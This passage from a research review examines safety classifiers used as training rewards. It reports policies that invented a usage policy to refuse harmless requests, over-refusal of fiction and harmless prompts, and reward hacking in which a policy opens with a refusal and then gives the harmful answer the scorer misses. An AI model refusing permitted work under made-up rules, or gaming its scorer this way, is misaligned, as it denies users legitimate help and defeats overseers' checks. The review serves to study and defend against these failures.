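The errors the judge accepted looked ordinary. In one example, every step is correct except the final addition. The policy had learned to write more of the fluent wrong solutions that the judge already tended to accept, and hadn't adopted a strange format or a hidden message.

Two differences may explain why Jev held up better. First, it missed fewer bad answers at the start, and Wang found that judges that separated right from wrong solutions better before training were fooled less by the end. Second, safety training gives the policy an easier way to earn a high reward without fooling the judge. A chat model can already refuse, which works at least if the reward doesn't penalize refusals, whereas a small model can't easily solve more problems. Even when Wang rewarded correct results directly,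 the larger policy improved by only 5.4 percentage points and the smaller one showed no clear gain.

### Refusals followed by harmful answers

Replacing Jev with WildGuard produced the clearest case of a policy adopting a form that its scorer misses. Answers that the scorer confidently passed but gpt-oss-120b judged harmful rose significantly in one run, from 0.95 to 2.01 percent of answers to harmful prompts. The rise in the other run, from 1.18 to 1.54 percent, wasn't significant.

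Most of the answers behind this rise open with a refusal and then give the user what they asked for. Feng and colleagues had already found this refusal shortcut in WildGuard, and a developer could have used their test to learn about this kind of answer before training.

The policy still became safer overall. In the run with the significant rise, the harmful answers that gpt-oss-120b detected fell from about 10 to 3 percent of all answers, calculated by dividing the amount by the share. But WildGuard confidently passed 66 percent of the remaining harmful answers, compared with 10 percent early in training. The run resembles the third row of the invented table.

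Qwen3Guard, the other reference judge, showed no rise in either run. It labeled as unsafe only 18 of 310 such answers from late in training. Feng and colleagues had found the refusal shortcut in Qwen3Guard too, which probably explains the disagreement. If Lee and colleagues had used Qwen3Guard as their only reference, they would have concluded that the policy wasn't exploiting WildGuard.

No human checked these answers, so gpt-oss-120b may have overstated the harm in them. Its judgments get some support from StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark whose grader rates how useful an answer is for a harmful request. Llama's score rose from 0.018 before training to 0.046 after one WildGuard run and 0.031 after the other. All three scores are low on a scale from 0 to 1, but training against a safety classifier should have lowered the score.

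It is unclear why the policy continued to comply after refusing, since the reward on harmful prompts gave no credit for helpfulness. If the policy already tended to comply, adding a refusal at the start may have been enough to avoid the penalty, so training against WildGuard would have put little pressure on it to drop the rest. The reward on borderline prompts, which discouraged refusals, may also have kept the policy answering.

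### What people thought of the missed answers

For two of the runs with Jev's probability reward, two annotators labeled 200 of Llama's answers from the last 50 steps. The researchers chose more of the answers on which the scorers disagreed or Jev was uncertain:

| Answers | Number | Labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both say safe | 98 | 0.1% (adjusted for sampling) |
| Jev confidently passes, Qwen3Guard flags | 60 | 13.3% |
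| Jev is uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |
| Jev confidently flags | 2 | – |

The 60 flagged passes include answers that Qwen3Guard rated "controversial", but the amounts given above count only those it rated unsafe. There were 18 of these, and people labeled two of them harmful, so the reference judge seems to have overstated confidently passed harm about ninefold. In the two audited runs, that amount was about 1 percent of answers to harmful prompts late in training, so the true figure may be close to 0.1 percent. If the same proportion held for the 0/1 reward, its increase of 1.5 to 1.7 points would shrink to about 0.2 points. Nobody audited the 0/1 reward runs, though, and answers that spread because of a different reward could be more or less harmful.

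All of these estimates are imprecise because the samples are small. Two out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 35 percent. The paper gives an interval of 5.0 to 23.3 percent for the 13.3 percent estimate.

The labels are a larger problem. The annotators' Cohen's kappa was only 0.21, so they agreed little more often than chance. When they disagreed, the final label came from one designated annotator. The harmful rate among the 60 flagged passes would have been 33.3 percent if a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, and zero if both had been required.

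According to the final labels, ten confidently passed answers were harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them when given the same question as Jev. Two much stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same single answer.

Catching one answer in ten is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 45 percent. The result is therefore good evidence that a frontier model would not catch most of what Jev misses, but it can't show that such models catch almost nothing. The result also depends on disputed labels. For each of the ten answers, at least one of the two annotators had not called it harmful, so the judges may have been right to pass some of them.

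The stronger judges did much better on the answers Jev was unsure about. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged eight of the nine answers in that group that people labeled harmful, but also about a quarter of the harmless ones.

### Policies that learned to refuse too much

In other published runs, policies exploited safety rewards mainly by refusing. For example, the Qwen Team's first reward made its model refuse nearly everything, and Kim and colleagues saw answers shrink in their early runs. Some of the runs with Jev had the same problem despite the reward for not refusing. Qwen2.5 had refused 17.9 percent of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. After training on Jev's probability, it refused 47.8 percent in one run and 76.9 percent in the other.

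*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a milder version. The developers trained the model on harmful, borderline and harmless tasks, using a judge that took the type of task into account. During reinforcement learning, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent, and its compliance rate on harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later training stage reversed much of both changes.

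Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer or refuse questions about images, some of them risky. One reward checked only the structure of the output and strongly favored refusing. A large reference model classified 42.6 percent of the smallest trained model's answers as reward hacking, and 18.3 percent of the largest's. Another reward also compared answers with reference answers, which reduced these figures to 25.5 and 11.9 percent. The trained models increasingly refused harmless questions and repeated stock refusals. The first reward encouraged this almost directly, so we can infer little from the experiment about what models would learn to exploit when the flaw in a reward is less obvious.

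Ordinary preference training can also make models overly cautious with everyday requests, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists among its examples of reward hacking.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges that graded general quality, including harmlessness, from 0 to 9. One Llama 3.1 8B policy learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. It did this in every answer the researchers inspected, more than 100 in total. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these answers high scores even after the researchers added instructions aimed at the trick, which is another reason to be careful about using it as a reference.

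Refusing too much makes a model less useful, but it doesn't let harmful content past the scorer. The Qwen Team's second reward is more relevant to that risk because it penalized refusals of harmful requests. The figures in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* allow a rough check of the risk. With reasoning mode off, WildGuard classified 35.3 percent of the model's answers as unsafe before training and 1.9 percent after. An LLM judge classified 52.5 percent as unsafe before training and 13.5 percent after.

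At least 17.2 percent of the answers before training must therefore have been ones that the LLM judge flagged and WildGuard passed. After training, the figure was between 11.6 and 13.5 percent. Such answers became less common, but they went from at least a third of everything the LLM judge flagged to at least 86 percent of it. With reasoning mode on, the possible ranges before and after training overlap, so such answers may not have become less common. The LLM judge may simply be stricter than WildGuard, and the training reward came from a third scorer, Qwen3Guard 4B.

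### No known drift into stories, codes or other languages

No model trained on a safety reward seems to have drifted into fiction, personas, ciphers or another language on its own in a published run. Khursheed and colleagues' model learned to answer harmful requests phrased as mathematics, but they deliberately rewarded it for doing so.

Few people have looked for such drift. The appendices of *Jev-as-a-Reward* break the results down by run, reference judge and health topic, but not by the form of the answer. Some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which contains plain and disguised harmful requests, so the policies may well have written some harmful stories or role-play. If these became more common among the confident misses, the published figures wouldn't show it.

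The nearest documented case involves models' reasoning rather than their answers. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes how models rewarded only for correct final answers develop unusual and occasionally unreadable language in their written reasoning. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable. A safety scorer that can't distinguish harmful from harmless encoded text would leave encoded answers similarly unconstrained, but these models weren't trained against a safety scorer, and their final answers didn't drift in the same way.

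A refusal opening is also much easier for a policy to discover than a cipher. Chat models often write refusals, so the policy only has to combine two things it already does. The runs with Jev also limited answers to 512 tokens, which left little room for a story that includes a method, and they ended after 300 steps. In Liu and colleagues' work, the policy that invented usage rules began to improve rapidly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

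## What narrows the gap, and what does it cost?

A developer whose scorer misses harmful answers in some forms can retrain the scorer, convert answers into a form it judges more accurately, look for harm in a model's internal activations, or lower the threshold for flagging harm. Retraining on counterfactual answers, as HaloGuard's developers did, mainly corrects a scorer's reliance on the request. Other kinds of retraining address the answer's form directly.

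### Training a scorer to give equal scores

Wu and colleagues, who built *reWordBench*, also tried to fix the weakness it measures. They had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every answer in a training set and penalized their reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. For each answer, training minimizes

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α × (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, ỹ its paraphrase, RM the reward model's score and s the score in the training data. The weight α was 10. If s is 1 and the model scores the original 1.5 and the paraphrase 3.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 40, so training mostly pulls the two scores together.

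For comparison, the researchers trained another model that treated each paraphrase as an extra answer with the same target score s. The table gives pairwise accuracy on safety questions in percent, and the drops in percentage points:

| Training | Original pairs | Transformed pairs | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
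| Paraphrases as extra data | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Equal-score penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

The penalty reduced the overall drop from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but the model's accuracy on transformed safety pairs fell by 2.2 points. The safety gap narrowed only because accuracy on the original pairs fell even more, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have counted this as a success. In the other three subject areas, accuracy on transformed pairs rose by 3 to 4 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety was different because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

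Paraphrases are an exception. Both methods helped with them, and they were the one form included in the training data. Subtracting each drop from the accuracy on original pairs gives an accuracy on paraphrased safety pairs of about 73 percent for the standard model, 75 percent with the penalty and 77 percent with paraphrases as extra data. Training on stories might help with stories in the same way, though Wu and colleagues didn't try it.

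The penalty is appropriate only if both versions deserve the same score, which the researchers couldn't strictly guarantee even for paraphrases. They note that putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so their benchmark compares rankings instead of raw scores.

The assumption is much weaker for fiction. A model that rewrites a harmful answer as a story may drop a quantity or a step, and the penalty would then teach the scorer to treat a harmless story as harmful. People confirmed the labels of all 100 stories in *Know Thy Judge*, but a training set needs thousands. A story is also often a poor reply to a factual question, so a general-quality reward model should score it lower, and only a separate safety score should stay the same. For hate speech, even the safety score may need to change, because the fictional setting can change what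 the text expresses.

With ciphers, the equivalence is exact, because a program can encode and decode the text without loss. But a scorer that can't read the cipher can't learn to match the scores properly. Suppose it gives every encoded answer the same score, c. The formula then reaches its minimum when the plain answer gets c + (s − c)/11, so the differences between plain answers shrink to an eleventh of their proper size. Harmless and harmful plain answers would still rank correctly in theory, but noise could more easily reverse their order.

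### Covering more languages

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes a guard classifier with about half a billion parameters that supports 100 languages but trains on only 13. It is built on XLM-R, which had already learned from unlabeled text in all 100. To choose the 13, the researchers translated a set of harmful prompts into each language and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the translations for each language. They used these averages to cluster the languages into eight groups, then picked one or two languages from each. They trained the guard on translations of Aegis 2.0, the dataset behind the Nemotron guards.

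The larger version of CREST has an average F1 of 84.8 across six test sets in 11 languages that the researchers class as low-resource and left out of training, compared with 86.3 in English. On the test set drawn from JailbreakBench's labeled answers, it scores 86.6 in those languages and 88.7 in English. Training on one language seems to help with related ones, as the Galician results in *MM-EVAL* suggested. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, nearly as high as one trained on Assamese (84.7). Across the Indian language group, training on Hindi gave 86.3, compared with 82.7 for training on Chinese.

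These averages make the guard look better than it is, because several of the test sets consist largely or entirely of harmful requests, and a guard can get a high F1 on such a set by flagging everything. JailbreakBench is more demanding because it matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. Flagging all 200 would give an F1 of 66.7. CREST averages 73.7 across the 11 languages but scores only 68.6 in Thai. Its wide coverage therefore seems to come with many false alarms.

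The non-English versions of the six test sets are machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set with region-specific safety labels, the larger CREST model scored 56.8, while DuoGuard, a guard model of similar size, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly handle context, so it offers little help with fiction.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, work on the policy instead of the scorer. They start with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request and calculate how strongly the policy favors the safe one:

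RG = log P(safe answer) / its length − log P(unsafe answer) / its length

The paper's "reward gap" compares the policy's own probabilities for the safe and unsafe answers, without a separate scorer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 1.58 in English, meaning the safe answer was about 4.9 times as likely per token as the unsafe one. In Swahili, the gap was 0.05, and the safe answer was only 1.05 times as likely. The model failed to refuse 9 percent of harmful requests in English and 57 percent in Swahili.

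Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) trains the policy to match its strongest language:

loss = (β × RG in Swahili − RG in English)² + change in the English representations

The English gap is computed from a frozen copy of the model, so the target stays fixed. The constant β sets the scale, and the last term discourages changes to what the model already does in English.

With only 100 answer pairs per language, MPO reduced Llama's average failure rate on MultiJail from 31.9 to 6.0 percent. The best of the nine other training methods reached 11.5 percent. In Swahili the rate fell from 37.8 to 10.8 percent. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and conversation stayed about the same. But the preferred answers in training were all refusals, and those tests aren't designed to measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

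The result depends heavily on the reference language. Llama's failure rate rose to 58.2 percent when the researchers used Bengali instead of English. A developer could apply the same objective to a reward model by requiring the difference between its scores for safe and harmful answers to be as large in Swahili as in English. That would probably also copy the English scorer's faults, including any tendency to score refusals as safe.

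MPO does not change the scorer's own gap. It helps later reinforcement learning because a policy that already refuses in Swahili will rarely write the harmful Swahili answers that a weak scorer could reward.

### Translating before scoring

The evidence is mixed on whether a scorer that works well in English can handle other languages if every answer is first translated into English. A similar step, decoding a cipher before scoring, made Llama Guard far more effective.

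Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, compared translation with an alternative. They took a model trained on English preferences and measured how much that training had raised the probability of a given answer. This increase serves as a reward, because preference training makes the kinds of answers that people prefer more likely:

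reward = β × log [P after training(answer | English request) / P before training(answer | English request)] − α × length

The answer stays in its original language, and only the request is in English, with an added instruction about which language to answer in. The last term discourages long answers. To check these rewards, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the better answer in 100 pairs per language:

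| Reward | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English request, original answer | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Request in the answer's language | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| English request, translated answer | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Reward model trained on multilingual preferences | 65 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

The figures are the percentage of pairs on which the reward agreed with GPT-4o. For translated answers, the two agreed on 187 of 400 non-English pairs (47%), which is no better than guessing. Training on these scores also made the model worse in every language except English.

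Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, evaluate MPO by having GPT-4o translate each answer into English and then classify it as a safe refusal, unsafe or irrelevant. They justify this with OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o supports low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali, but a comparison with native speakers' labels would be stronger evidence. They also count irrelevant answers as failures, so some of MPO's improvement may come from fewer irrelevant answers rather than fewer harmful ones.

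The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other. Yang and colleagues used translation to rank answers by general quality, where small differences in wording can decide the result. Their reward also depends on the exact probability of the text, and translation replaces the text the policy wrote. Telling a refusal from a page of instructions is a much coarser task, and a judge can do it from a clumsy translation. The translators may also have differed in quality. Yang and colleagues didn't measure safety, so their result is a warning about translated rewards in general.

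Safety scoring falls between these two tasks, because the scorer has to notice whether the text still contains a usable method. A translator with safety training might also soften a harmful answer or refuse to translate it. Scoring both the original and the translation and keeping the more severe verdict would protect against some translation failures, but it would cause more false alarms and require an extra model call for every answer. A good first test would be to translate the harmful Hindi answers that HaloGuard missed back into English and count how many it then catches.

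### Reading a model's internal activations

Another proposal is to detect harm from a model's internal activations rather than from the wording. The hope is that a model internally represents a disguised request as harmful even when it answers it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open chat models with 38 monitors. One monitor, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts.

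The test set has 1,712 harmful prompts, reworded or given a persuasive or jailbreak-style framing, and 536 harmless ones that look suspicious. The typical model refused 32 percent of the harmful prompts and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. A monitor is useful only if it does better than these refusals, which models already make without one.

Comparing the share of harmful prompts caught isn't enough, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. One that flagged a random half of all prompts would catch 50 percent of the harmful ones and appear to beat the model's refusals easily, but it would also flag half of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, about 24 of the 536. At that rate, the median results were:

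| Method | Harmful prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24 |
| The model's own refusals | 32 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44 |

The reading just before the reply mostly reflects the model's decision to refuse, so the last result is less of a success than it looks. When two models disagreed about whether to refuse a prompt, each model's reading tended to follow its own decision. A monitor that relies on this reading therefore tends to miss the same harmful prompts the model does. Part of the monitor's advantage also came from how the researchers counted refusals, by searching replies for standard phrases. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or softened answers,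 or refusals worded differently.

At the matched rate, the monitors that were mostly independent of the model's decision caught no more than the model's refusals did. All of them had been nearly perfect on prompts similar to their training data, which is another reason to distrust a benchmark that resembles the training set.

This study examined only prompts. Activations recorded before the model answers can't show whether the answer will contain operational detail, so these results don't rule out monitors that read activations while the model writes. Such monitors would still need the same matched comparison, and the cipher-trained probes described earlier were never tested on harmless encoded requests.

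The study also shows that the choice of harmless examples can easily hide false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts with alarming words, a simple probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the model's refusals did. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59 percent of harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models refused only 4 percent of them. Harmless role-play and fiction can resemble those wrappers, so a developer who calibrated a monitor this way could block a lot of legitimate writing without noticing.

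### What a stricter scorer does to fiction

Writers already run into false alarms. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tests AI tools on design tasks for interactive stories, such as dialogue, puzzles and game rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four of the benchmark's harmless prompts, two of them for puzzles, and its safety filter labeled them as prohibited cyber content even after several attempts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

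The model that graded the results had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to rate one puzzle under two sets of grading instructions, so the researchers kept an older model's ratings. For some prompts, they also had to add a statement that the content was fictitious. If a judge refuses to grade an answer during training, it returns no score, and the developer's default value becomes the reward.

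The refusals Koenitz and colleagues recorded show that false alarms on fiction still happen with recent models. But their study wasn't designed to measure over-refusal, and a handful of refusals among dozens of prompts can't give a reliable rate. The refusals also came from filters in finished products, not training rewards.

A lower threshold makes them more common, and the cost grows quickly when harmful stories are rare. Suppose a scorer checks 10,000 stories, of which 100 are harmful. In this invented example, lowering the threshold has the following effect:

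| Threshold | Harmful stories missed | Harmless stories blocked | Share of blocked stories that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 198 (2%) | 26% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 495 (5%) | 15% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,485 (15%) | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 15 more harmful stories and blocks 297 more harmless ones, about 20 for each extra catch. Lowering it further to 0.1 blocks 99 more harmless stories for each extra catch. If half of the stories were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the first step would block only one more harmless story for every five extra catches. A threshold that looks sensible on a balanced benchmark can therefore be far too strict for ordinary fiction.

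A false alarm in a chatbot's filter blocks one story, but in training it lowers the reward for a harmless story and makes the policy less likely to write others like it. If the scorer reacts to menacing dialogue, the policy may learn to avoid villains altogether, even in conversations that no filter checks. The same thing happens when the reward is based on the unsafe probability without a threshold, if the scorer gives harmless thrillers a higher unsafe probability than bland stories.

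How much harmless fiction it is acceptable to block depends on the harm being prevented. It may be worth blocking a hundred thrillers to catch one story with a usable recipe for a biological weapon, but clearly not to catch a mild insult. Separate thresholds for different kinds of harm would be more sensible than one strict threshold for all fiction.

### Testing a scorer before it becomes a reward

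Before using a scorer as a reward, a developer should measure its errors on the same content in every form that the policy is likely to use. A reasonable start is 200 harmful answers in plain English, each with a harmless twin that keeps the topic, vocabulary and length but leaves out the operational detail. The developer then converts both versions into the other forms:

| Form | How to produce it | What people need to check |
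|---|---|---|
| Story or character's speech | Rewrite the answer | Whether each version still contains, or still lacks, a usable method |
| Hypothetical | Add the framing and leave the answer unchanged | A small sample |
| Cipher or code | Encode it with a program | Whether decoding restores the text |
| Low-resource language | Translate it, preferably by hand | Native speakers relabel every answer |

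Two people should label each rewritten answer under written rules that cover fiction, without seeing the original label or the scorer's score. If they often disagree, the developer should improve the rules before interpreting the scorer's error rates. With 200 harmful answers per form, a measured miss rate of 10 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 7 to 15 percent. With 50 answers, the range is about 4 to 21 percent. The set contains dangerous text, so the developer should restrict access to it and keep it out of the scorer's training data.

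The developer should report the false negative and false positive rates for each form, at the setting that training will use. Pairing each answer with an openly harmful request and an innocent-looking one would show whether the score depends on the request. The developer could also check whether any harmful answer would earn a higher full reward than a good refusal.

The test has to continue during training, because the policy will produce answers that are not in the test set. Every 50 steps or so, the developer can sample new answers to harmful prompts, record each one's form, and compare the scorer's ratings with those of a reference judge that made different errors from the scorer on the test set. A growing share of stories, code or unexpected languages is a reason to look more closely, even if the reward is rising and the reference judge flags no problem.

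People should also read some of the answers that both scorers passed. If 2 percent of those answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one. Before retraining the scorer or changing the reward, the developer should put any harmful answers found this way into a new test set, along with a harmless counterpart for each. If the developer decides in advance what miss rate will stop the run, a bad result will be harder to explain away once the training has become expensive.
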